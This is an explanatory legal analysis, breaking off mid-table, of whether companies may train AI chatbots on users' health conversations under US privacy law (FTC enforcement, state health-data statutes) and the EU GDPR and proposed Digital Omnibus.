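Five companies launched health products that can receive medical records between January and March 2026. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared them in a study and summarised the results for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). According to *The health AI agent rush*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health came first, on 7 January, followed by Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, Amazon's Health AI, Microsoft's Copilot Health and Perplexity Health. All five connect to medical records through intermediaries such as b.well, and to wearables and wellness apps. When Christakis compared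 them, they were available only in the United States.

ChatGPT Health is a separate space inside ChatGPT. At launch, OpenAI said that ChatGPT could use a user's ordinary chats when answering in Health, but would not use information or memories from Health in ordinary chats. OpenAI also promised not to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its products, on Health conversations.

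Christakis measured the five products against a standard of his own called "sealed mode", a protected setting for sensitive conversations. It has six parts:

| Part of sealed mode | What the five products offer |
| --- | --- |
| No training | All five promise not to train foundation models on health data |
| No advertising | No advertising in the health space |
| Separate personalisation | All five store health chats apart from ordinary ones |
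| Strict limits on retention | Only Perplexity publishes retention periods, and only in part |
| Little human review | Four of the five describe it vaguely or not at all |
| Encryption that keeps the provider itself out | None |

The companies did best on the promises that are easiest to make. Encryption that prevents the provider from reading chats would matter most in cases like the one where a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them, since OpenAI could not have produced readable text without a way to decrypt it. This encryption would also make the product harder to build, because the model needs the unencrypted question to answer it.

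Christakis compared what the companies say publicly about their products and did not test how the products behave. The sixth standard is very demanding, and a company could reasonably object that no mainstream chatbot meets it. The missing retention periods and vague accounts of human review are harder to excuse, because a company could fix both by publishing a page of text.

Christakis also writes that none of the five consumer products operates as a HIPAA-covered entity. This seems right for ChatGPT Health and Copilot Health but less certain for Amazon, which first offered Health AI to patients of One Medical, its chain of clinics. A chat in a tool that One Medical provides to patients could be PHI even if the same chat in the later public version is not.

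### What the promise not to train leaves out

The largest omission from OpenAI's promise not to train on Health conversations is ordinary chats. When OpenAI launched Health, it said 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, and they were already doing so without connecting any records. If Daniel's sibling asks in the main chat window with the model-improvement setting on, OpenAI may train on the question. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT would suggest moving such conversations into Health, but that helps only if the user notices and accepts the suggestion, which may come after they have sent the sensitive message.

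Christakis mainly objects that the companies bundled stronger privacy with record-sharing, so a person who wants only the privacy has to use a product designed to collect as much health data as possible. The companies could have first offered a protected space for conversations in every country and added medical records later where the law allowed.

The promise is also worded narrowly. A company that does not train its "foundation models" on health chats could still use the chats for product analytics or quality improvement. Amazon describes training on "abstracted patterns without directly identifying information". This could mean counts of how often people ask about seizure medicine, which are fairly harmless, or rewritten conversations in which a 34-year-old starting chemotherapy in a small town might still be recognisable. Users have no way to tell which kind of data Amazon is using.

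The same difficulty arises when a company promises not to train foundation models on health chats but trains a safety classifier on them. The company has kept its promise, but a classifier trained on identifiable text can memorise some of it, and most users would probably feel misled.

Intermediaries such as b.well add a further risk because they handle the records on their way to the chatbot, and a promise by OpenAI or Microsoft binds only the company that made it. Someone checking whether a product trains on Daniel's records therefore also has to read the intermediary's terms.

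### How the FTC enforces privacy promises

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important enough to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. A company that promises not to train on health chats and then does so is legally a clear case of deception. In the classifier example, the company would rely on its exact words, but the FTC would consider how an ordinary reader understood them.

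Section 5 also limits how companies can change their promises. Christakis points out that companies can modify their privacy policies at any time, which is true for later conversations, but older ones have more protection. Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, promised not to rent out customers' personal information and then changed its policy to allow this. In a 2004 case, the FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information the company had already collected. A chatbot company that drops its no-training promise should therefore ask for users' consent before it trains on their old health chats.

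If a company has promised nothing, the FTC has to show that its practice is unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In Daniel's case, it should be easy to show that he could not have avoided the injury, because he couldn't have changed a setting on a service he never used. Substantial injury is harder to show, since training on one message rarely causes an injury that anyone can identify.

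Three settlements show how the FTC has applied these powers to health data:

- Flo, a period and fertility tracker with more than 100 million users, promised to keep health data private. The FTC alleged that it told Facebook, Google and others when users were pregnant or having a period. In the 2021 settlement, Flo agreed to obtain consent before sharing such data and to tell the recipients to destroy what they had. It paid nothing.
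- GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription medicines, agreed in February 2023 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The FTC alleged that it had sent information about users' medicines and conditions to advertising companies, despite promising not to.
- BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million, which went to refunds. It had allegedly given Facebook and other companies the email addresses of people seeking therapy.

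In Flo users' private lawsuit, a California jury found in August 2025 that Meta had broken the state's law on recording confidential communications by collecting data from the Flo app.

Unlike Flo, GoodRx paid a penalty because the FTC also accused it of violating the Health Breach Notification Rule. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of this rule. The rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that maintain personal health records. They must notify the people affected and the FTC if someone acquires identifiable health information without the person's authorisation.

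In *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021), the FTC interpreted the Health Breach Notification Rule broadly. Under this reading, an app that shares sensitive health information without the user's authorisation has had a breach, even if no hacker was involved. The rule also covers an app that can draw information from several sources, even if only one of them supplies health information. The FTC had not yet enforced the rule when it issued this statement, and its first case was against GoodRx.

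The FTC withdrew that statement in the second half of 2026, which probably changes little. In its *Rescission of Policy Statement*, the agency says that the statement had provided minimal benefit and that a 2024 revision of the rule had superseded it. The revised rule itself counts an unauthorised disclosure as a breach. As evidence that health privacy remains a priority, the FTC also cites its July 2026 action with several states against the telehealth company Hims & Hers over allegedly deceptive privacy practices.

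ChatGPT Health fits the definition of a personal health record in the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule fairly well, because it combines medical records with data from wellness apps. It is less clear whether an ordinary chatbot fits. Many can now draw on several sources, such as a user's email and calendar, but the FTC would also have to show that a general chatbot offers health services or tools as the rule defines them.

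Even when the rule clearly covers a product, it is unclear whether internal training triggers it. The rule concerns someone acquiring information without authorisation, and a company that trains on chats it already holds has not obviously disclosed anything. If the model later repeated Daniel's details to a stranger, that would be a disclosure, and the company would have to notify the people affected within 60 days. If there were 500 or more of them, it would have to tell the FTC at the same time. It would first have to work out whose details the model had revealed, which could be difficult.

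### Orders to delete models

A fine may be smaller than the value of the model a company built with the data, so the FTC has required some companies to delete the models as well.

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app, to users as young as eight. The app collected names, email addresses and birth dates, along with children's weight, height, food and exercise. US law requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information online from a child under 13. Kurbo let users register themselves if they said they were at least 13, and the government alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to lie. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13, and the app let them keep using it.

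The companies settled in March 2022. They paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data they had collected illegally. They also had to destroy any models or algorithms they had developed even partly with that data. From then on, they could keep a child's data for no more than a year after the child last used the app.

The words "in part" matter for a company that keeps updating its chatbot. Suppose a company promises not to train on health chats, but a labelling mistake lets 200,000 of them into its March fine-tuning run. It makes the April model by training the March model further, and the May model from the April one. An order worded like Kurbo's would cover all three models, even though the April and May runs used no health chats. If the company kept its February model and clean records of later training data, it could restart from that model and lose about three months' work. If it kept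 neither, it might have to restart from a much older model.

Kurbo's settlement rested on a children's privacy law, but the FTC has obtained similar orders without relying on such a law. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models built from users' photos, after allegedly misleading users about the feature and keeping photos it had promised to delete. In 2023, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete the videos its staff had unlawfully reviewed, along with any models derived from them. Of these cases, Ring's is the most similar to that of a chatbot company training on private conversations.

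None of these orders involved a general-purpose language model used by hundreds of millions of people. Deleting such a model would harm many people who had nothing to do with the violation, so the FTC might settle for a ban on using the data in future. The companies also agreed to the orders, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could have imposed them. The FTC's position has been weaker since 2021, when the Supreme Court limited its power to recover money through the courts in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Still, a developer can't rule out an order to delete a model, and keeping earlier versions costs much less than retraining from scratch.

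Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so Daniel can't sue under section 5 or the Health Breach Notification Rule, even if the agency decides not to act.

### Washington's consent requirement

Under Washington's My Health My Data Act, a company may collect consumer health data only with the person's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the person requested. The Act defines "collect" to include processing, so the requirement applies to training.

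The company needs the text of a health question to answer it, but answering doesn't require training a later model on that text, so training requires consent. The Act defines consent as a clear affirmative act, and a company cannot obtain it through general terms of use or a misleading design. A training setting that is on by default would not qualify as consent.

Training on chats is not "necessary" to provide the service users asked for, even if they want a chatbot that keeps improving. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users opt out of training and still answer their questions, which is good evidence that the service works without it. A company that trains by default on all chats from Washington therefore has to filter out the health conversations reliably or ask for separate consent.

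The exception covers a service requested by the person the data is about, and Daniel requested nothing. Read literally, the Act would require his consent before the chatbot could even answer his sibling's message about him. The Attorney General seems very unlikely to bring that case, but the same reading is much more plausible for training, and under it the sibling's consent would not be enough.

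The Act also gives people a right to have their health data deleted, and the company has up to six months to delete it from backups. Nobody has settled whether a model's weights are among the records the company must delete.

People can sue under the My Health My Data Act through Washington's Consumer Protection Act, and a court can triple their damages, up to $25,000. They have to show an injury to their business or property, and distress alone doesn't count. Someone who paid for a subscription because of a false privacy promise might meet that test, but Daniel, who paid nothing, would struggle to. The first lawsuit under the My Health My Data Act, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps, so it offers little guidance on AI training.

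### Other states

Several other states restrict the use of health data, but most leave enforcement to the state:

| State | Rule on health data outside HIPAA | Can individuals sue under it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | Consent unless necessary for a requested service | Yes, with proof of injury |
| Nevada | Similar to Washington's, with a narrower definition | No |
| Connecticut | Consent to process sensitive data, including health data | No |
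| Maryland | Processing only if strictly necessary for a requested service | No |

Maryland's law is the strictest of the four on training. In the other three states, a company can ask users for permission to use their health data for more than the service they requested. Maryland requires strict necessity even when the user consents, so a developer would have to argue that training is part of the service or exclude Maryland users' health chats from training.

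California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act can treat a business as a health care provider if it offers software designed to hold people's medical information, which could well include new consumer health chatbots. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents limit how businesses use their sensitive information. Since 2025, it has also stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, which makes it harder for a company to argue that a model contains no personal information if it has memorised a person's details.

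Utah bans companies that supply mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information, with some exceptions. The ban does not stop a supplier from training its own AI on that information. New York's legislature passed a strict health privacy bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it that December.

About twenty states had general privacy laws by the end of 2025, and most of these laws require consent for processing sensitive data such as a diagnosis. Ohio had no general privacy law, so an Ohio user's protection depends mainly on the FTC and the company's own promises, unless the company processes the chat in Washington. A developer could apply Washington's rule everywhere, which would mean losing some training data but not having to work out where each user lives.

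### Extending HIPAA or writing a new law

The main federal proposal is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, introduced in 2025 by Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee. The committee approved it 22-0, and Johnson reported in August 2026 that it was going to the full Senate. If it does not pass both houses before the current Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

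The bill would direct HHS, in consultation with the FTC, to write privacy, security and breach notification rules for companies that hold health data outside HIPAA. The rules would have to be at least as protective as HIPAA, carry similar penalties, and give people a right to ask for deletion. Hospitals would have to warn patients who request their records that HIPAA will no longer protect the copies. This warning would be useful to patients who are about to connect a chatbot to their records.

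People who would rather extend HIPAA to consumer chatbots have a reasonable case. Its security and breach rules already exist, and compliance staff know them. Patients could send their records to an app without losing protection, and many already believe that HIPAA covers any health information. A chatbot that reads someone's lab results does something close to what a clinic does, so it seems odd that HIPAA protects what a patient writes to a clinic but not the same message sent to a chatbot.

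But if Congress simply made chatbot companies covered entities, HIPAA might permit more training than critics of the current gap expect. A company could argue, as the Ohio hospital can, that tuning its assistant on users' health chats was quality improvement and needed no consent. The sibling might then have less control than Washington's law gives now. HIPAA also gives patients no general right to deletion, and they can't sue under it.

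If HIPAA were extended to consumer chatbots, it would be hard to decide which chats it should cover. If it covered everything a chatbot company holds, recipes and homework would become protected health information. Limiting it to health conversations would require every company to use a detector, and even a good detector misses some of them. A new law would face the same difficulty, but it could set a standard for detectors and specify what happens to the conversations they miss.

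A new law is the better choice if it requires opt-in consent for training on health chats. Without that requirement, it would mostly add security rules while the training continued. Whether it overrides state laws matters almost as much. HIPAA leaves more protective state laws in place, and a federal law that overrode Washington's could leave people there worse off. Writing the detailed rules would also take years. HHS proposed its latest Privacy Rule changes in January 2021 and published the final version in November 2026, even though they only amended an existing rule.

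The GDPR already applies to health data in the European Union, whoever holds it. Christakis argues that the five health products are missing from Europe because their record-sharing features raise questions under the GDPR and medical device rules, and that offering only the privacy protections would face no new obstacle. For now, Daniel's sibling in Germany can't move the question into a protected health space and has to rely on the GDPR's limits on what the company may do with an ordinary chat.

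## Finding a lawful ground under the GDPR

To train on the question about Daniel, the company behind the German consumer chatbot needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, as it would for processing any personal data. Because the question reveals that Daniel is ill, the company also needs an exception to Article 9's ban on processing special category data. An Article 9 exception does not replace the Article 6 ground, as the CJEU confirmed in December 2023 in a case about a German medical service that had assessed one of its own employees (C-667/21).

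An Article 6 ground is usually easier to find than an Article 9 exception. Article 6 lists six grounds, including legitimate interest, which companies can rely on for commercial projects. Legitimate interest is not among the ten exceptions in Article 9.

### Who needs the permissions

The controller is responsible for both permissions. For the consumer chatbot, the controller is the company. For a German hospital's patient portal, it would be the hospital, with its vendor as the processor. Article 28 allows a processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions. If the vendor trains its own product on the chats, it is the controller for that training under the GDPR, regardless of its label in the contract, and it needs its own ground and exception. The hospital also has to justify handing over patients' messages for the vendor's purposes. If the two plan the training together,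 they are probably joint controllers under Article 26, and Daniel can exercise his rights against either.

### Whether training fits the original purpose

Under Article 5(1)(b), a company has to collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. If the chatbot company clearly told users when it collected their chats that it would also train on them, training is one of the original purposes. If it said only that it would answer questions, training is a new purpose. The company then needs consent or has to pass the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which has five factors:

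- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the company collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are special category data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

Most of these factors weigh against training on the question about Daniel. The sibling wanted an answer about a medicine, which is only loosely linked to training a later model. The data concern health, and Daniel has no relationship with the company. The likely consequences are small, though, since one chat rarely leaves a recoverable trace, and good safeguards would make them smaller.

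In *Digi* (C-77/21), decided in 2022, the CJEU considered a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a test database after a server fault. The court saw a specific link between correcting such errors and providing the service that customers had paid for, so the new use could be compatible with the original purpose. But the provider should have deleted the copy once it had finished testing. Reading a failed chat to fix a bug resembles what Digi did, but training a general model on the chat does not, and what the model learns from it is hard to delete afterwards.

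A company that adds training to its privacy notice in June therefore can't assume that the new notice covers chats from May. Daniel never saw either notice. Article 14 normally requires a company to inform people whose data it got from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company has no contact details for Daniel, so it would probably rely on that exception.

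### Legitimate interest in three steps

Contract is a poor Article 6 ground for training because the CJEU requires the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract, and chatbots still answer users who have opted out of training. Consent works only for people the company can ask. That leaves legitimate interest, which Article 6(1)(f) allows if the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

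The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained how to apply this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority, the lead supervisor for many large technology companies in Europe.

The company first has to identify an interest that is lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gave developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example, so a chatbot company should easily meet this requirement. A precise description helps later in the test. The company can judge which data it needs for "reducing wrong answers about drug interactions", while "improving our services" would justify collecting almost anything.

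The processing must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the aim equally well. Pharmacists could write example questions about seizure medicine and chemotherapy, so the company would have to explain why those would not be good enough. One reasonable answer is that real users ask vaguer and stranger questions than pharmacists invent, but this doesn't justify keeping Daniel's name, the town or the date.

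The company then weighs its interest against those of the people concerned. The EDPB looked at the nature of the data, the context, the possible consequences and what people could reasonably expect. It warned that describing the training in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to create that expectation. A user who has seen a clear notice next to a training switch might expect training, but Daniel has no reason to expect it because he doesn't know that the chat exists.

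In its July 2023 judgment on Meta (C-252/21), the CJEU accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest but doubted that this interest could override users' rights, given how much data Facebook collected and how heavily this affected them. A chatbot company would say that it uses chats only for training and does not build advertising profiles from them. That is a real difference, though health questions are often more intimate than browsing data.

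Measures that go beyond what the GDPR already requires can tip the balance in the developer's favor. The EDPB's examples include masking personal details, leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on them, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. The delay matters for chats because it gives users time to delete a message they regret before it is used for training.

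Legitimate interest is probably a sufficient basis for training on ordinary chats if the company gives clear notice, filters the data and offers a working opt-out. It is a much weaker basis for using the health details of someone who never used the service. The EDPB's opinion does not cover Article 9, so a company that passes all three steps of the legitimate interest test still needs an Article 9 exception to train on health data.

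### A model trained without a lawful ground

The EDPB also considered what happens to a model that was trained unlawfully. Suppose the chatbot company fine-tuned its March model on health chats without a lawful ground.

If an unlawfully trained model retains personal data and the company that trained it also runs it, the data protection authority has to decide case by case whether the training makes the later use unlawful too. That depends partly on whether training and deployment are separate purposes. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test.

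If a German hospital licenses the model, it becomes a controller for its own use and must check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The EDPB expects the hospital to consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. A hospital cannot audit a developer's entire training set, so in practice it would ask for documentation, search for published decisions and record what it found. It should check more thoroughly if the model was tuned on patients' conversations.

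If a company trained a model unlawfully but can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use. Whether the model is anonymous depends on what personal data someone could extract from it. This gives companies an unwelcome incentive to train first and make the model anonymous afterwards, although an authority can still fine them for the training itself.

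Authorities can also restrict the processing or order a company to delete the unlawfully processed data. Where that isn't possible, the EDPB accepts that they can order deletion of the whole dataset or the model. Any such order must be proportionate. The FTC's Kurbo settlement went further and required the destruction of every model built even partly on the data, so a European company may have a better chance of keeping a model after retraining it.

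### The Article 9 exceptions and Daniel's message

Four of the ten exceptions are plausible candidates for training on health chats. None of them covers the sibling's question.

| Exception | Why it fails for the question about Daniel | Where it could work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit consent | His sibling cannot consent for him | Users' chats about their own health |
| Data manifestly made public | The chat is private, and Daniel didn't write it | Posts that people publish about themselves |
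| Provision of care | The company is not treating Daniel | A hospital improving its own service |
| Research | Commercial product training is unlikely to qualify | A properly run study with a basis in law |

#### Explicit consent

Daniel is an adult, so his sibling could consent for him only with legal authority, such as a power of attorney or an appointment by a German court. Authority to make decisions about his treatment would not obviously cover AI training.

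Explicit consent is more useful for chats in which people discuss their own health. The company has to ask a specific question, such as "May we use this conversation, including the health details, to train our models?", and the user has to actively agree. The CJEU ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not consent, so a training setting that is on by default does not count either. The company must not deny chatbot access to users who refuse.

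Consent is a workable basis for deliberate fine-tuning on health conversations, though companies tend to dismiss it because few people would give it. If one user in twenty agreed, a million health chats would still yield 50,000, and the Yale researchers fine-tuned their models on 10,000 records. The people who agree might differ from those who refuse, and the company would still need to remove chats about relatives.

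#### Data manifestly made public

This exception applies only to data that the person concerned has manifestly made public. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the CJEU held that users must have explicitly chosen to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. If Daniel's sibling publishes the chat through a shared link, that is the sibling's choice, so Daniel's data remain protected.

Suppose Daniel had written about his cancer in a public post. In October 2024, the CJEU held in *Schrems* (C-446/21) that a man's public statement about his sexual orientation did not permit Meta to process data on the subject that it had obtained elsewhere. By the same reasoning, Daniel's post would not allow the company to train on a private chat about his seizure medicine.

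#### Provision of care

Article 9(2)(h) covers medical diagnosis, treatment and the management of health care services. The processing must be based on EU or national law or on a contract with a health professional. The people handling the data must also be under a duty of professional secrecy, which a general chatbot company does not owe its users.

German hospitals are in a stronger position because, since March 2024, the country's Health Data Use Act has allowed health care providers to reuse their own patients' data for quality assurance and research, subject to safeguards. The Act generally forbids them to share the data with third parties for these purposes. This resembles HIPAA's provision for health care operations. A hospital can probably tune its own assistant on patient chats, but a vendor that wants the same chats for a commercial product needs another legal basis.

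#### Research

The GDPR defines scientific research broadly and does not exclude companies. The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) needs a basis in EU or national law. In Germany, section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act allows research on special category data without consent if it is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the person concerned.

A study of how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice to cancer patients could qualify as research, but routine training of the next release almost certainly would not. EU governments have been debating where to draw the line. A draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) would require authorities to look at a project's objective characteristics, not only at what the company calls it. Romania wanted to include product development by small firms,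 while France asked for research to be free from undue pressure. The final Council position uses a principle-based definition, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

The remaining exceptions are even less promising. For example, the vital interests exception applies only when the person is unable to consent, and the exceptions for substantial public interest and public health need a specific law.

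### Datasets that mix ordinary and sensitive data

The CJEU's 2023 judgment on Meta makes it difficult for a chatbot company to argue that it is not trying to use health data and only wants to train on a hundred million chats, some of which happen to mention illnesses.

Germany's competition authority had forbidden Facebook to combine users' accounts with data on their visits to other websites and apps without their consent. Some of those sites concerned sensitive subjects such as health, politics or dating. The CJEU held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as one block and cannot separate them at the time of collection, even one sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9, whether or not the company intended to collect that item.

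Chat logs fit this description well. Users type everything into one box, so the company cannot tell in advance whether the next message will be about cooking or chemotherapy. A strict reading of the ruling would prohibit training on any unfiltered log of realistic size, because some of the people in it will not have given explicit consent.

The company's best reply is that storing a chat to answer a question and copying it into a training set are separate operations. If it removes the health conversations in between, Article 9 should apply only to what is left. This seems the better reading, since the strict one would give companies no reason to filter. But a detector with 95% recall would still miss thousands of health conversations in every million chats. The detector also has to read the question about Daniel to recognise it, which is itself processing of his health data, and no Article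 9 exception clearly covers this step. An authority is unlikely to punish a company for it, but the gap is a sign that Article 9 is poorly suited to large collections of free text.

### Meta in Cologne and OpenAI in Rome

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had asked for the ban that month, and the training was due to start four days after the ruling.

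The court accepted Meta's legitimate interest under Article 6. It found no less intrusive alternative that was equally effective. It also gave weight to the posts being public, the removal of direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users' ability to object or make their posts private.

On Article 9, the court reasoned that users who post publicly about their own health have made that information public. For the harder case of posts about other people, it borrowed an idea from a 2019 CJEU judgment on search engines (C-136/17), under which the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine once someone asks it to remove a link. On this view, Meta would have to act on a third party's health data only after that person complained.

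That reasoning would leave Daniel with very little protection, because he would have to object to a conversation he has never heard of. It is also hard to reconcile with the CJEU's statement on mixed datasets, which doesn't require the person to object. The ruling came on an urgent application, so the judges decided quickly and without asking the CJEU, and other courts do not have to follow them. Meta was helped most by the fact that anyone could already read the posts, which isn't true of a private chat. The company in Daniel's case would be unwise to rely on the ruling.

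Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was stricter with OpenAI. It blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return about a month later, after OpenAI added information for users and a way to object to training. In December 2024, it announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had not identified a legal ground for training before launching ChatGPT. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante's remaining option is to appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court.

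Neither case settles whether the GDPR allows training AI on private health conversations, because the German one concerned public posts and the Italian authority's decision no longer stands.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed to settle much of this uncertainty in the Digital Omnibus, which it sent to the Council on 20 November 2025. The Commission said it did not intend to weaken protections, according to the Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The proposal's new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, and its new Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for special category data in AI training.

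In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the legitimate-interest article, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Member states explicitly opposed it in April, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The Council's June draft failed for lack of support, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*, and Ireland took over the negotiations. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) called for governments to reinstate "a clear, binding legal basis for AI development". A leaked Irish draft brought the article back that month as Article 88bis, and the Council adopted it in its negotiating position on 21 October.

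Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the Council's text in the most detail, and ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) explains the Commission's original.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c, with data minimisation, more transparency and an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis, with safeguards and the GDPR's existing right to object |
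| Health data in training data | Companies must try to avoid and remove them, or protect them if removal takes disproportionate effort | Only incidental leftovers; companies must delete what they find or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |

By mid-2026, the Council had tightened the sensitive-data exception. According to ztfr.eu, its compromise text also required companies to check regularly that their safeguards work and to document the results throughout the system's life. For health chats, these duties would make a poor detector harder to defend.

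#### The case for the change and the case against

Ministers present the package mainly as a way to cut costs. White reports that Ireland's Helen McEntee argued it would make it easier for businesses to operate across Europe while maintaining high privacy standards, and that her colleague Thomas Byrne expected it to increase competitiveness and innovation. The legal argument is stronger. Companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, but Cornelißen points out that this use has been legally disputed. A clear rule would settle the question without leaving it to authorities and courts in 27 countries. A strict reading of Article 9 would also make large-scale training permanently unlawful, since nobody can remove all the sensitive data from a huge dataset.

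The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, objects that Article 88bis would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb argues that the text assumes a company's interest overrides people's rights, even for people who were never its customers and for data typed decades ago. It also points out that the added references to the right to object and to organisational measures only repeat existing duties. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from the European teachers' unions (ETUCE), makes a milder version of the argument, warning of a presumption in favour of AI that would tilt the balance. It also objects that the leaked draft had dropped the Commission's exclusion for children.

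noyb probably goes too far in claiming that training would become lawful automatically. As Cornelißen notes, the Council's article refers to Article 6(1)(f), and weighing the company's interest against people's rights is part of that provision. But noyb is right that the Council's safeguards are weaker than the Commission's. The Commission proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas a company can refuse an objection under the existing right if it has compelling grounds. A court might also read the new article as a sign that the legislature considers AI training valuable, which is the effect that the teachers' unions fear.

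The dispute over Article 88bis matters less for Daniel than it might seem, because that article concerns only Article 6, and the company would still need an exception under Article 9. Latvia argues, in comments published by the Council of the EU, that an Article 9 exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's principle of applying the same rules to all technologies. A hospital that finds stray health data in an ordinary database would get no such exception, which seems hard to justify.

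Germany may have supported the article while opposing the overall package. noyb writes that the Council approved the article with Germany's support, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported complaints about the package concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. noyb's *KI* (2026) reports that Germany wanted even more freedom for AI companies, including limits on people's rights to information and correction.

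#### Where Parliament stands

The changes cannot become law until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, and Parliament has not adopted its position. Rudl reports that Parliament plans to adopt one in February 2027, too late to meet the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders set for all the simplification packages.

Parliament's position is still uncertain. Its negotiators presented a first draft report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). The draft would strengthen privacy protections and reverse some of the proposed easing, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, which scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. The civil rights organisation Liberties suggested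 in June that Parliament might be more willing than the Council to reduce protections, but that was before the draft report appeared and before the Council reversed its position on legitimate interest.

Until the two institutions agree, the existing GDPR applies. A company that trains on German health chats today cannot rely on either article.

### Deliberate training on health chats

Even if the Council's position became law unchanged, it would not permit a company to choose conversations for fine-tuning because they are about health. According to a note from the Council of the EU's presidency, the exception should apply only where the company does not aim to process special category data. A company that picks out 50,000 chats about medicines to improve its medical answers does aim to process such data, so it would need explicit consent or another existing exception.

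General training is harder to classify. Suppose a company trains on all its chats without filtering them, not seeking health data but knowing they are there. Health data on the scale that OpenAI reports are hard to call incidental, particularly when the company advertises how many people ask it about their health. The exception fits much better if the company first runs a good detector and about 1% of the remaining chats still contain health information. The Council's wording therefore mostly helps companies that filter before training.

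The company might also say that it trains on health chats to make the chatbot safer for patients. The draft recitals would let it count such benefits to users and society when it weighs its legitimate interest, but this would help it meet only the requirements of Article 6.

In a separate track of the Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, the Commission did propose a route for deliberate use of sensitive data. According to ztfr.eu, a new Article 4a would let companies process special category data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work as well. They would have to delete the sensitive data afterwards. A company could use such a rule to check whether its chatbot gives worse answers to people with epilepsy, but not to make the chatbot better at medicine in general.

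Under the Council's text, a company that found the message about Daniel in a training set would have to delete it. If the company found the message only after training, it could not cut that one message out of the weights, so it would have to stop the model from reproducing it, probably with a filter on the model's output. The filter would need some record of what to block, so the company might have to keep Daniel's details to protect them.

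### Impact assessments

A company that plans to train on health chats at scale has to do a data protection impact assessment before it starts. Article 35 requires one whenever processing is likely to result in a high risk to people, and lists large-scale processing of special category data as an example. The German authorities' list of activities that always require an assessment includes using AI to manage interactions with people.

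A company that filters out health chats should still do one, because the filter itself reads health data from every user. Article 35(7) sets out four things that the assessment must contain at a minimum:

| Required content | What it might cover for the German chatbot |
| --- | --- |
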